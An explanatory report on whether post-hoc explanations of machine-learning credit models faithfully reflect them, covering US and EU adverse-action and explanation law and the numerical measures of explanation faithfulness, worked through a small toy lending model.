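# Explainable AI for credit and loan decisions: can a post-hoc explanation be as faithful as the model it explains?

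## How does a lending model reach a decision, and what is a post-hoc explanation of it?

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Lenders adopted it decades ago, and for most of its history the models were simple enough that a credit analyst could read one and see how each entry in an applicant's record affected the result. Some lenders now use machine-learning models, which pick up more complicated patterns and often predict default more accurately, but people cannot follow their workings in the same way. The field of explainable AI tries to make such models understandable. Much of it consists of post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the developers have finished the model.

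A lender has to justify its refusals to the people it refuses and to its supervisors, and an explanation that misreports what the model did is a poor justification. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Judging it requires knowing what a lending model computes.

### From a credit file to a denial

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender obtains a file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people borrow and repay. The file shows, among other things, how old the applicant's accounts are, any late payments (delinquencies), how many other lenders have recently checked the file for a new application (inquiries), and utilisation, which is the card balance divided by the credit limit. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by a nonprofit research centre,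 reports that US lenders built their models largely on data from three nationwide bureaus and on logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

To build such a model, developers take past borrowers, record whether each one defaulted within a fixed period, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the borrower's file. A lender usually sees repayment only on accounts it opened (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*), so the data leave out the people it turned away.

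For a new applicant, the finished model gives a probability of default, which most credit models calculate on another scale, the log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example where information about an applicant's card debt raises the estimated probability from 10% to 20%. The odds go from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80, a factor of 2.25, so the log-odds rise by ln 2.25, or 0.81. The same increase in log-odds would raise a very safe applicant's probability only from 1% to about 2.2%. Effects can be added together on this scale, and the result still converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

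The last step is to apply a cutoff. If the lender will accept a default probability of up to 10%, it denies everyone whose log-odds of default exceed ln(0.10/0.90), about −2.2. The cutoff is a business choice and not part of the model, so a lender willing to accept more risk could use the same model and approve an applicant whom the first lender denied.

### How a scorecard adds points

The classic readable model is the logistic scorecard. Its developers sort each characteristic into categories, such as bands of utilisation, and give every category a value that goes by the name of weight of evidence:

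weight of evidence = ln (share of defaulters in the category ÷ share of non-defaulters in the category)

If a utilisation band contains 30% of past defaulters but only 10% of the borrowers who repaid, its weight of evidence is ln 3, about 1.1. The regression then gives each characteristic one coefficient. If the coefficient for utilisation is 0.8, being in that band adds 0.8 × 1.1, or roughly 0.9, to an applicant's log-odds. Lenders normally rescale these amounts into whole-number points, but the score is still a sum, so anyone with the scorecard can see what each characteristic contributed.

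The drawback of this simplicity is that a category counts the same for everybody. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that utilisation of 85% receives the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent overdue accounts. A credit analyst would probably worry more about the second borrower's balance. The scorecard also adds points for the short file and the late payments, but it cannot make the balance itself count for more.

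### When one factor depends on another

A small example makes the difference concrete. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a credit model with four risk factors. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency raises them by 3 and a large number of inquiries by 2.5, each regardless of the rest. Adding a starting value of −8 and the 10% cutoff to their example turns it into a complete toy model:

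log-odds = −8 + 4 (if short history and high utilisation occur together) + 3 (if there is a delinquency) + 2.5 (if there are many inquiries)

An applicant with all four factors has log-odds of −8 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is a default probability of 82%, and the lender denies the application. Four factors that are each present or absent make sixteen possible files, but the model has only eight different outputs because short history and high utilisation matter only as a pair.

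| Short history with high utilisation | Delinquency | Many inquiries | Log-odds | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −8 | 0.03% | approve |
| no | no | yes | −5.5 | 0.4% | approve |
| no | yes | no | −5 | 0.7% | approve |
| no | yes | yes | −2.5 | 7.6% | approve |
| yes | no | no | −4 | 1.8% | approve |
| yes | no | yes | −1.5 | 18% | deny |
| yes | yes | no | −1 | 27% | deny |
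| yes | yes | yes | 1.5 | 82% | deny |

An ordinary scorecard cannot reproduce this table, because it gives a fixed number of points for a short history and a fixed number for high utilisation, then adds them. Neither changes anything alone, so each must get zero points, yet the two together must come to 4. A developer could add "short history and high utilisation" as a separate characteristic, but only if they already suspected the pattern.

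Machine-learning models learn such combinations without anyone specifying them. Gradient-boosted trees are the type that matters most in credit. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The training algorithm builds the trees one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree sends the applicant through a series of yes-or-no splits to an end point, which has a number attached. One tree could produce the joint effect in the toy model by splitting on length of history and then, on the short-history branch only, on utilisation. The end point for a short history with high utilisation would have the value 4, and the others would have 0.

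Neural networks compute joint effects differently. They consist of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. If each factor is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a unit that computes short history + high utilisation − 1, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative, gives 1 only when both factors are present. Multiplying its output by 4 gives the joint effect.

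The toy model is useful because it has only eight outputs, so we can see how it works without software and check any explanation against it. In a production model, training would spread the "4" over hundreds of trees and mix it with other effects. FinRegLab reports that the most complicated lending models use hundreds or thousands of inputs, some of which the algorithm has derived from the raw data, and relationships that can change in direction as well as size from one applicant to the next. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated such a case, in which the age of a credit file could count for or against an applicant depending on utilisation.

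### How many lenders use such models

Surveys show that most financial firms use AI, but they reveal much less about its use in loan decisions. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but that figure includes chatbots and document summaries. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 86% of 196 British firms reported using AI, and that figure also includes such uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives more relevant figures, with classical machine learning in use or on trial at 76% of financial technology firms and 73% of traditional institutions. But its definition of classical machine learning includes logistic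 regression, so a bank that uses only a scorecard could count.

The best evidence on credit scoring comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. The workshops behind its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) included ten banks that use AI for credit scoring. These were about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in production, which implies a total of about fifteen out of roughly 110 supervised banks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number grew between 2023 and 2024. Banks in the workshop sample scored credit mainly with models based on decision trees and used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. They tended to run the new models alongside older tools, with staff making the final decision except on some small retail loans. None used generative AI for scoring.

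American figures are harder to find. FinRegLab wrote in 2023 that lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week. According to its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), uncertainty over what regulators expect is still holding back adoption, particularly at small and mid-sized banks. Some banks start with a "second look", using a machine-learning model only for applications that a traditional model has declined.

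### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a lending model a black box either because it is too complex to follow or because it is kept secret. When a model is too complex, even developers who can see every number in it cannot trace how the inputs combine into a given output. A scorecard may be a page of simple addition and still be opaque to an applicant because the lender or vendor treats it as a trade secret. Disclosure would end the secrecy but would do little about complexity, since a full printout of a large neural network is no easier to follow than the network itself. A rejected applicant may face both problems.

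Post-hoc explanation is mainly a response to the complexity of models, and lenders differ on how well it works. Most banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some said they could name the main risk drivers behind an output but not the detailed decision process. The ECB also found that the banks did not share an understanding of what "explainability" means in practice.

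### What a post-hoc explanation looks like

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms, and the toy applicant can illustrate them.

- A surrogate model is a simpler model, perhaps a short scorecard, that an analyst fits to the original model's outputs, either for all applicants or only for those who resemble one person. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is a well-known method for building one.
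- A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output, for instance how far the delinquency pushed up the log-odds. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the method that lenders and vendors mention most.
- A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the decision: with low utilisation and everything else as it was, the applicant's log-odds would have been −2.5 and the lender would have approved.
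- A rule states conditions that are enough to settle the outcome: the lender denies anyone with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, however few inquiries there are.

The table shows that the counterfactual and the rule are both exactly true of the toy model, although one mentions a single factor and the other mentions three. So two explanations can differ without either being false.

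Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all applicants. Bank staff who check whether a model relies on sensible relationships need a global explanation, while a rejected applicant needs a local one, and substituting one for the other can mislead. In a toy model, high utilisation adds 4 to the log-odds for applicants with a short history and nothing for those with a long one. If half of all applicants have short histories, the average effect is 2, which is not the effect for any applicant.

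The explanation a consumer reads is usually further removed from the model than any of this. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, and they generally do so with reason codes, which are stock phrases such as "length of credit history too short". Several hundred model inputs can't be matched one-to-one with a few dozen phrases, so someone has to group the inputs. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that merges related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise (several measures of credit history become one), computes an attribution for each factor, and then reports the few factors with the largest contributions. Some inputs also have to be grouped for technical reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as one block because utilisation is balance divided by limit, so changing one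 while holding the others fixed would describe a file that no applicant could have.

Errors can therefore enter when a method computes the attributions and when the lender turns them into phrases. Even flawless attributions would lose some information in the second step. A notice to the toy applicant could list "short credit history" and "high utilisation" as separate reasons. Both factors contributed to the denial, but the list would not show that each counted only because the other was present.

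## What must a lender tell a rejected applicant?

US lenders have to name the right factors but don't have to explain their effect, so a notice that lists the toy applicant's risk factors without showing how they combined would probably be legal. In the European Union, applicants can get a fuller account of how a system used their data, though usually only if they ask.

### The American duty to give reasons

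Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending, and two years later amended it to require lenders to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected that lenders who had to explain their refusals would find it harder to discriminate, that rejected applicants would learn where their credit record fell short, and that applicants rejected because of a mistake would have a chance to correct it.

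All of this depends on the reasons being true. Suppose the credit bureau has recorded the toy applicant's credit limit wrongly, and the real utilisation is low enough for approval. If the notice left out utilisation, the applicant would have little reason to check the recorded limit.

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes for most lenders, turns the Act into detailed rules. Section 1002.9(b)(2), reproduced in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that "credit references are insufficient" was too vague because it did not tell the applicant what was wrong with his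 references.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the regulation, contains most of the detail. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness looks odd to the applicant. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score enough to be a principal reason, the notice must mention it. If the lender refused the application under a rule that excludes everyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must mention the bankruptcy. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give an incomplete application as the reason.

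The interpretation also covers decisions that involve both a scoring model and an employee. The reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score falls in a grey band and an employee then refuses the loan. The interpretation does not mention "second look" arrangements, but by analogy, a lender should probably give reasons from both the traditional and the machine-learning model when both reject an applicant.

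The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough and "too short a period of residence" is optional. It does not require a set number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help. Its interpretation also does not specify how large a factor's contribution must be to make it "principal".

A post-hoc feature-attribution method usually meets the requirement to list factors the model "actually scored", because it assigns its numbers to the model's own inputs. But it can rank those factors wrongly. If it puts a minor factor third and the real third factor seventh, every factor on the notice may have played some part in the decision, and the lender will still have omitted a principal reason. Under Regulation B, the accuracy of an explanation therefore depends mostly on whether it identifies the largest contributions.

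Turning the ranking into standard phrases creates a further risk. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of reasons. Under the notes to these forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, lenders should change the checklist if it lacks the reasons they usually use. Ticking a reason that was not a factor in the decision does not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

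A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if credit inquiries are one of them. These factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for other reasons, so the CFPB does not accept the factors as a substitute for the reasons behind the decision.

### Two approved ways of choosing the reasons

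The official interpretation gives two example methods for a lender that uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average is taken either from applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or from all applicants.

The choice can change the answer. For example, suppose a scorecard has three characteristics and a pass mark of 80, and the lender refuses an applicant who scores 45.

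| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Inquiries | 20 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

This applicant did worst on utilisation when compared with people who barely passed, but worst on length of credit history when compared with everyone. The scorecard is readable and both calculations are correct, but the results differ because each calculation uses a different reference profile, the applicant or group with whom the lender compares the person it refused. On a scorecard with twenty characteristics, the two methods could produce different sets of four reasons. The Act protects lenders that follow an official interpretation in good faith, so a lender could safely send either set.

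A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. That standard is awkward to apply to machine-learning models because both examples assume that each factor has its own score. In the toy model, a short history and high utilisation count only as a pair, so someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect before comparing each factor's share with an average. The procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo is one way to divide it, but the lender has no original factor scores against which to show that its results are substantially similar.

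Regulation B neither approves nor forbids approximate explanations. It is most naturally read as allowing a lender to use an approximate method as long as the resulting list of reasons is correct. Showing that the method was reasonable on average would not excuse an incorrect list.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For three years, the CFPB's explicit position, stated in circular 2022-03, was that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms and that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too opaque to explain. The CFPB added in a footnote that because post-hoc methods only approximate the model, a lender must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders could not just use the closest reason on a sample form. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too general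 if the lender had acted on detailed data about the applicant's spending.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed the clearest federal statement on post-hoc explanations. The withdrawal did not change the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation that the circulars relied on, and applicants can still sue under the Act.

A second change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy that treated everyone alike on paper could be unlawful because it put a protected group at a disadvantage. The CFPB now holds that the Act contains no such test. Lenders still may not design or apply neutral-looking criteria as deliberate stand-ins for a characteristic such as race. National Law Review lists the rule's other main changes, which concern statements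 that discourage people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of them changes the notice requirements. A notice might now help to expose fewer kinds of unlawful discrimination, at least in the CFPB's view, but the reasons it gives must be as accurate as before.

Bank supervisors want explanations for a different reason, which is to stop banks from losing money on models they do not understand. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, treats complexity as a source of risk and describes how banks can validate a model, normally before they first use it. When evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical, reviewers may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

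Supervisors accept post-hoc explanations as evidence about a model, but they set no standard for how faithful the explanations must be. The guidance does not cover what lenders should tell applicants. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

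It excludes generative AI, so it oddly covers a boosted-tree model that scores applicants but not a language model that drafts the denial letters. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Software that computes feature attributions arguably fits that definition. A bank that took this view would have to validate its explanation tool as well as its scoring model, which is close to what the CFPB wanted in 2022.

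### Colorado's new law

Colorado has gone further than the federal government in regulating automated decisions in general. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 law that had not yet taken effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including loan decisions. When such a decision goes against a consumer, the firm has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The consumer can ask the firm to correct wrong personal data and to have a person review the decision. The consumer cannot have scores or predictions corrected, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). An applicant could therefore dispute a late payment on the file but not the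 default probability that the model calculated from it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, mainly required firms to give an understandable explanation. A firm had to describe the decision and the system's role in it, and the bill left the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), drafted in August, added a requirement of accuracy. Under the draft, a firm had to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and it broke the law if it could not explain them accurately. A firm that relied on a score also had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it, but it could withhold trade secrets if it told the consumer it was doing so.

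That draft gave a firm little room to use an approximation it could not check. The department revised it in October and adopted final rules on 19 November, so the binding wording may differ.

For loan denials, federal law will probably continue to determine what counts as an adequate reason. National Law Review (2026) reports that the adopted rules let creditors satisfy the state duty with their federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The August draft required creditors to add information about the system and the consumer's rights. The state's standard would matter more for decisions that do not trigger a federal notice. The draft's example was a bank that sends a customer's card debt to collections because a model infers that the customer is unlikely to repay.

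The law applies from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may have to wait before enforcing it. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge issued an order on 27 April at the request of both sides. The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction.

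According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), the order bars enforcement of the 2024 law, while its timetable for xAI's request also applies to any law that replaces it. The law firm Moore & Van Allen, in its *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), reads the bar as covering the new law as well. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make its request, so the deadline is 17 December 2026 if the period began on 19 November. The firm notes that xAI might not make the request.

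### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied these provisions to credit scores in two judgments.

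In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose how it weighted individual factors. It also argued that the lender made any decision. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

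The same reasoning may apply to lenders that leave the final decision to staff, as the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly did. If staff nearly always follow the score, a court could treat the score as the decision. However, the SCHUFA case concerned an outside agency, not a bank's own model.

The second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), deals with the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is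 a counterfactual explanation.

European applicants are therefore entitled to an explanation that is both accurate and intelligible. The words "actually applied" mean that it must describe the real procedure, and the lender has to simplify because full disclosure would not be intelligible. It is less clear whether the lender may also approximate, since the court did not consider surrogate models or feature attributions. A summary that leaves out minor inputs can still be accurate about the others, but a surrogate may describe a procedure that the lender never applied. Counterfactuals largely avoid this problem, because the lender can check one by running the changed application through the original model.

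The court in the Austrian case also rejected Austria's general rule denying people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This gives European companies less control over what they withhold than Colorado's draft rules gave companies there.

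### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The GDPR right depends on showing that a decision was automated. Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit sets a lower threshold, giving applicants rights whenever the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can ask for human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and request a review of the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant promptly and, if it used automated processing, mention that fact and the right to a human assessment. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026.

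These words are mainly about intelligibility. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule against omitting a principal reason, and it does not address approximate explanations. Still, an account that misdescribed the assessment could hardly count as an explanation of it. National courts will have to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate, probably guided by the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

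Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A lender could arguably meet that standard without computing feature attributions, because the article concerns the decision as a whole and not the model's calculation. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for consumer loans. It may be more useful to mortgage applicants, whom the directive does not cover.

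Rejected applicants will probably have to wait to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until that classification applies.

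## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and how is that measured?

Lending rules in the United States and the European Union call for accurate reasons but do not specify how a lender should check them. Computer scientists have proposed many numerical tests of faithfulness, but these often give conflicting results for the same explanation. A lender therefore has to know what a test measures before relying on its score.

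### Why a convincing explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will act on a false account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst outcome.

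The same can happen in lending. Almost anyone would accept "late payments" as a reason for refusing a loan, whether or not the model counted them. The age of the applicant's car, the example in the official interpretation of Regulation B, sounds like an odd reason even when it did lower the score.

People's opinions therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

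*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of benchmark tasks for models that process text, found that a method can do better on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. It compared LIME on film reviews with attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that determine how much each word counts at one stage of the calculation. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for random choices. But the words LIME ranked highest had more effect on the model. Deleting them reduced its confidence by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for the attention weights.

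### Three things "as faithful as the model" could mean

An explanation could match the model's outputs, make correct claims about which inputs those outputs depend on, or describe the model's internal computation.

Matching outputs is the easiest criterion to check, but it applies only to explanations that produce outputs of their own, such as surrogate models. Treating a match as proof of faithfulness also assumes that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify in much of the literature. The toy model shows why this is doubtful. The rule "deny anyone with a short history and high utilisation who also has a delinquency or many inquiries" gives the same decision as the model for all sixteen possible files. But it treats the delinquency and the inquiries as interchangeable, while the model adds 3 to the log-odds for one and 2.5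 for the other. A lender with room for only one of them on a notice could not use the rule to choose between them.

A claim about how a model's output depends on its inputs is correct if changing the inputs affects the output, or leaves it unchanged, as the claim implies. For example, anyone can run the toy model to confirm that high utilisation counts only when the credit history is short. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and the reasons on a notice also contain claims of this kind, though those on a notice are rather vague.

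Describing the model's computation is more demanding. A decision tree can produce the toy model's joint effect by checking history before utilisation, while a neural network can produce it by adding the two together. Both give the same output for every file, but the statement "the model checks utilisation only if the history is short" is true only of the tree. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can detect this difference.

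An American notice mainly needs to be faithful to what the decision depends on, because the lender must name the factors "actually considered or scored" but need not describe the steps in the computation. The European court's phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied" sounds closer to the computation, but the court thought a counterfactual might be enough, and a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on the inputs.

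### What the common measures calculate

Jacovi and Goldberg argued for grading faithfulness on a scale, since an explanation simpler than the model is bound to be wrong somewhere. Most measures base the grade on how the model's output changes when the applicant's record is altered. In the formulas below, x is the record and s(x) is the model's score, with higher values meaning stronger support for the denial. R is the set of factors the explanation lists as important.

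**Infidelity**, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, applies to feature attributions:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is the list of amounts by which the tester reduces each input, and φ is the list of attributions. The explanation's predicted fall in the score is φ·I, the sum of each attribution multiplied by the reduction in its input. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. It measures whether the attributions have the right sizes, not just the right order.

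**Comprehensiveness** and **sufficiency**, in the form that DeYoung and colleagues gave them, apply to a list of named factors:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the named factors makes the model's score fall sharply, which indicates that the output depends on them. Sufficiency is low when the named factors alone are enough to maintain the model's score. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency value means the factors are closer to being sufficient.

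The two **prediction-gap measures** come from Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software package for comparing explanation methods. They add a little random noise to some of the inputs, which gives an altered record x′:

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on the k inputs ranked most important

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on all the other inputs

A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. The package averages both over every possible value of k. PGI is higher when an explanation ranks the inputs the model is sensitive to near the top, and PGU is lower when only inputs the model is insensitive to are left at the bottom. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the two metrics as checks against false positives and false negatives. Regulation B forbids both kinds of error in a notice.

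PGI and PGU use the absolute value of the change in the model's output, so they ignore its direction, which matters for a denial. If a long record of punctual payments helped an applicant a great deal, an explanation that listed it among the reasons for denial could still earn a high PGI, because the output is sensitive to it. Comprehensiveness would fall, because removing the record raises the estimated risk.

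Infidelity also depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. In the toy model, removing one factor at a time lowers the log-odds by 4 for the short history, 4 for utilisation, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. An attribution with those numbers has an infidelity of 0 under one-at-a-time changes. Shapley values average a factor's effect over all the orders in which factors can be switched on. They divide the joint effect of the short history and utilisation equally, giving 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so their infidelity under the same changes is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.

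Suppose the tester removes the short history and the high utilisation together. The one-at-a-time attribution predicts a fall of 8 when the real fall is 4, a squared error of 16, while the Shapley values predict the fall exactly. Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the best possible explanation depends on how the tester changes the inputs. Shapley values are the best explanation for one particular pattern of changes.

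### Two measures, opposite rankings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even when everyone agrees on the changes. Suppose the lender may give the toy applicant only two reasons, and "removing" a factor means marking it as absent. The applicant's log-odds are 1.5.

If the notice names utilisation and the delinquency, removing those two factors leaves log-odds of −8 + 2.5 = −5.5, a fall of 7, and keeping only those two gives −8 + 3 = −5, a gap of 6.5. If it names the delinquency and the inquiries, removing them leaves −8 + 4 = −4, a fall of 5.5, and keeping only them gives −8 + 3 + 2.5 = −2.5, a gap of 4. The table covers all six possible notices.

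| Reasons on the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, plus either utilisation or short history | 7 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries, plus either utilisation or short history | 6.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice with utilisation and the delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness, while the one with the delinquency and the inquiries scores better on sufficiency. The measures disagree because utilisation and the short history add 4 points only when both are present. Utilisation gets full credit under comprehensiveness, since removing it removes all 4 points, but no credit under sufficiency, since keeping it without the short history adds nothing. The prediction-gap measures conflict in the same way. If features are removed completely instead of perturbed with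 small noise, PGI gives the same numbers as comprehensiveness, and PGU the same as sufficiency.

The result also depends on which output the tester examines. If the tester examines only the decision, all six notices tie, because removing any two factors leads to approval and no two factors are enough for a denial.

### Testing a model on records that no applicant could have

Every altered record in the toy model is a possible credit file, but altering real credit data can produce impossible ones. If a tester deletes a delinquency but leaves "months since last delinquency: 3" in place, the record contradicts itself. The training data contained no such files, so the model's output for them may mean little.

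Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) analysed this problem for text models in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that altering the input causes any change in the output, but object that the size of the change may reflect accidents of training, such as the model's random starting weights, as well as what the model learned from data. By the same reasoning, an explanation could get different faithfulness scores for two credit models that agree on every real applicant.

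One remedy is to train models on altered inputs as well as normal ones, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. A lender that did this would have to validate a new model, and the scores would apply to that model, not the one that refused the applicant.

Another approach is to replace a removed factor with a value that fits the rest of the file. But suppose a model uses utilisation and ignores the number of cards, and people with many cards tend to have high utilisation. If the tester hides utilisation and infers it from the number of cards, the number of cards appears to affect the output. A notice that named it would break Regulation B, because the model never scored it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the two depends on the application. American notices seem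 to require truth to the model. Changing related inputs as a block, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with balance, limit and utilisation, at least avoids arithmetically impossible combinations.

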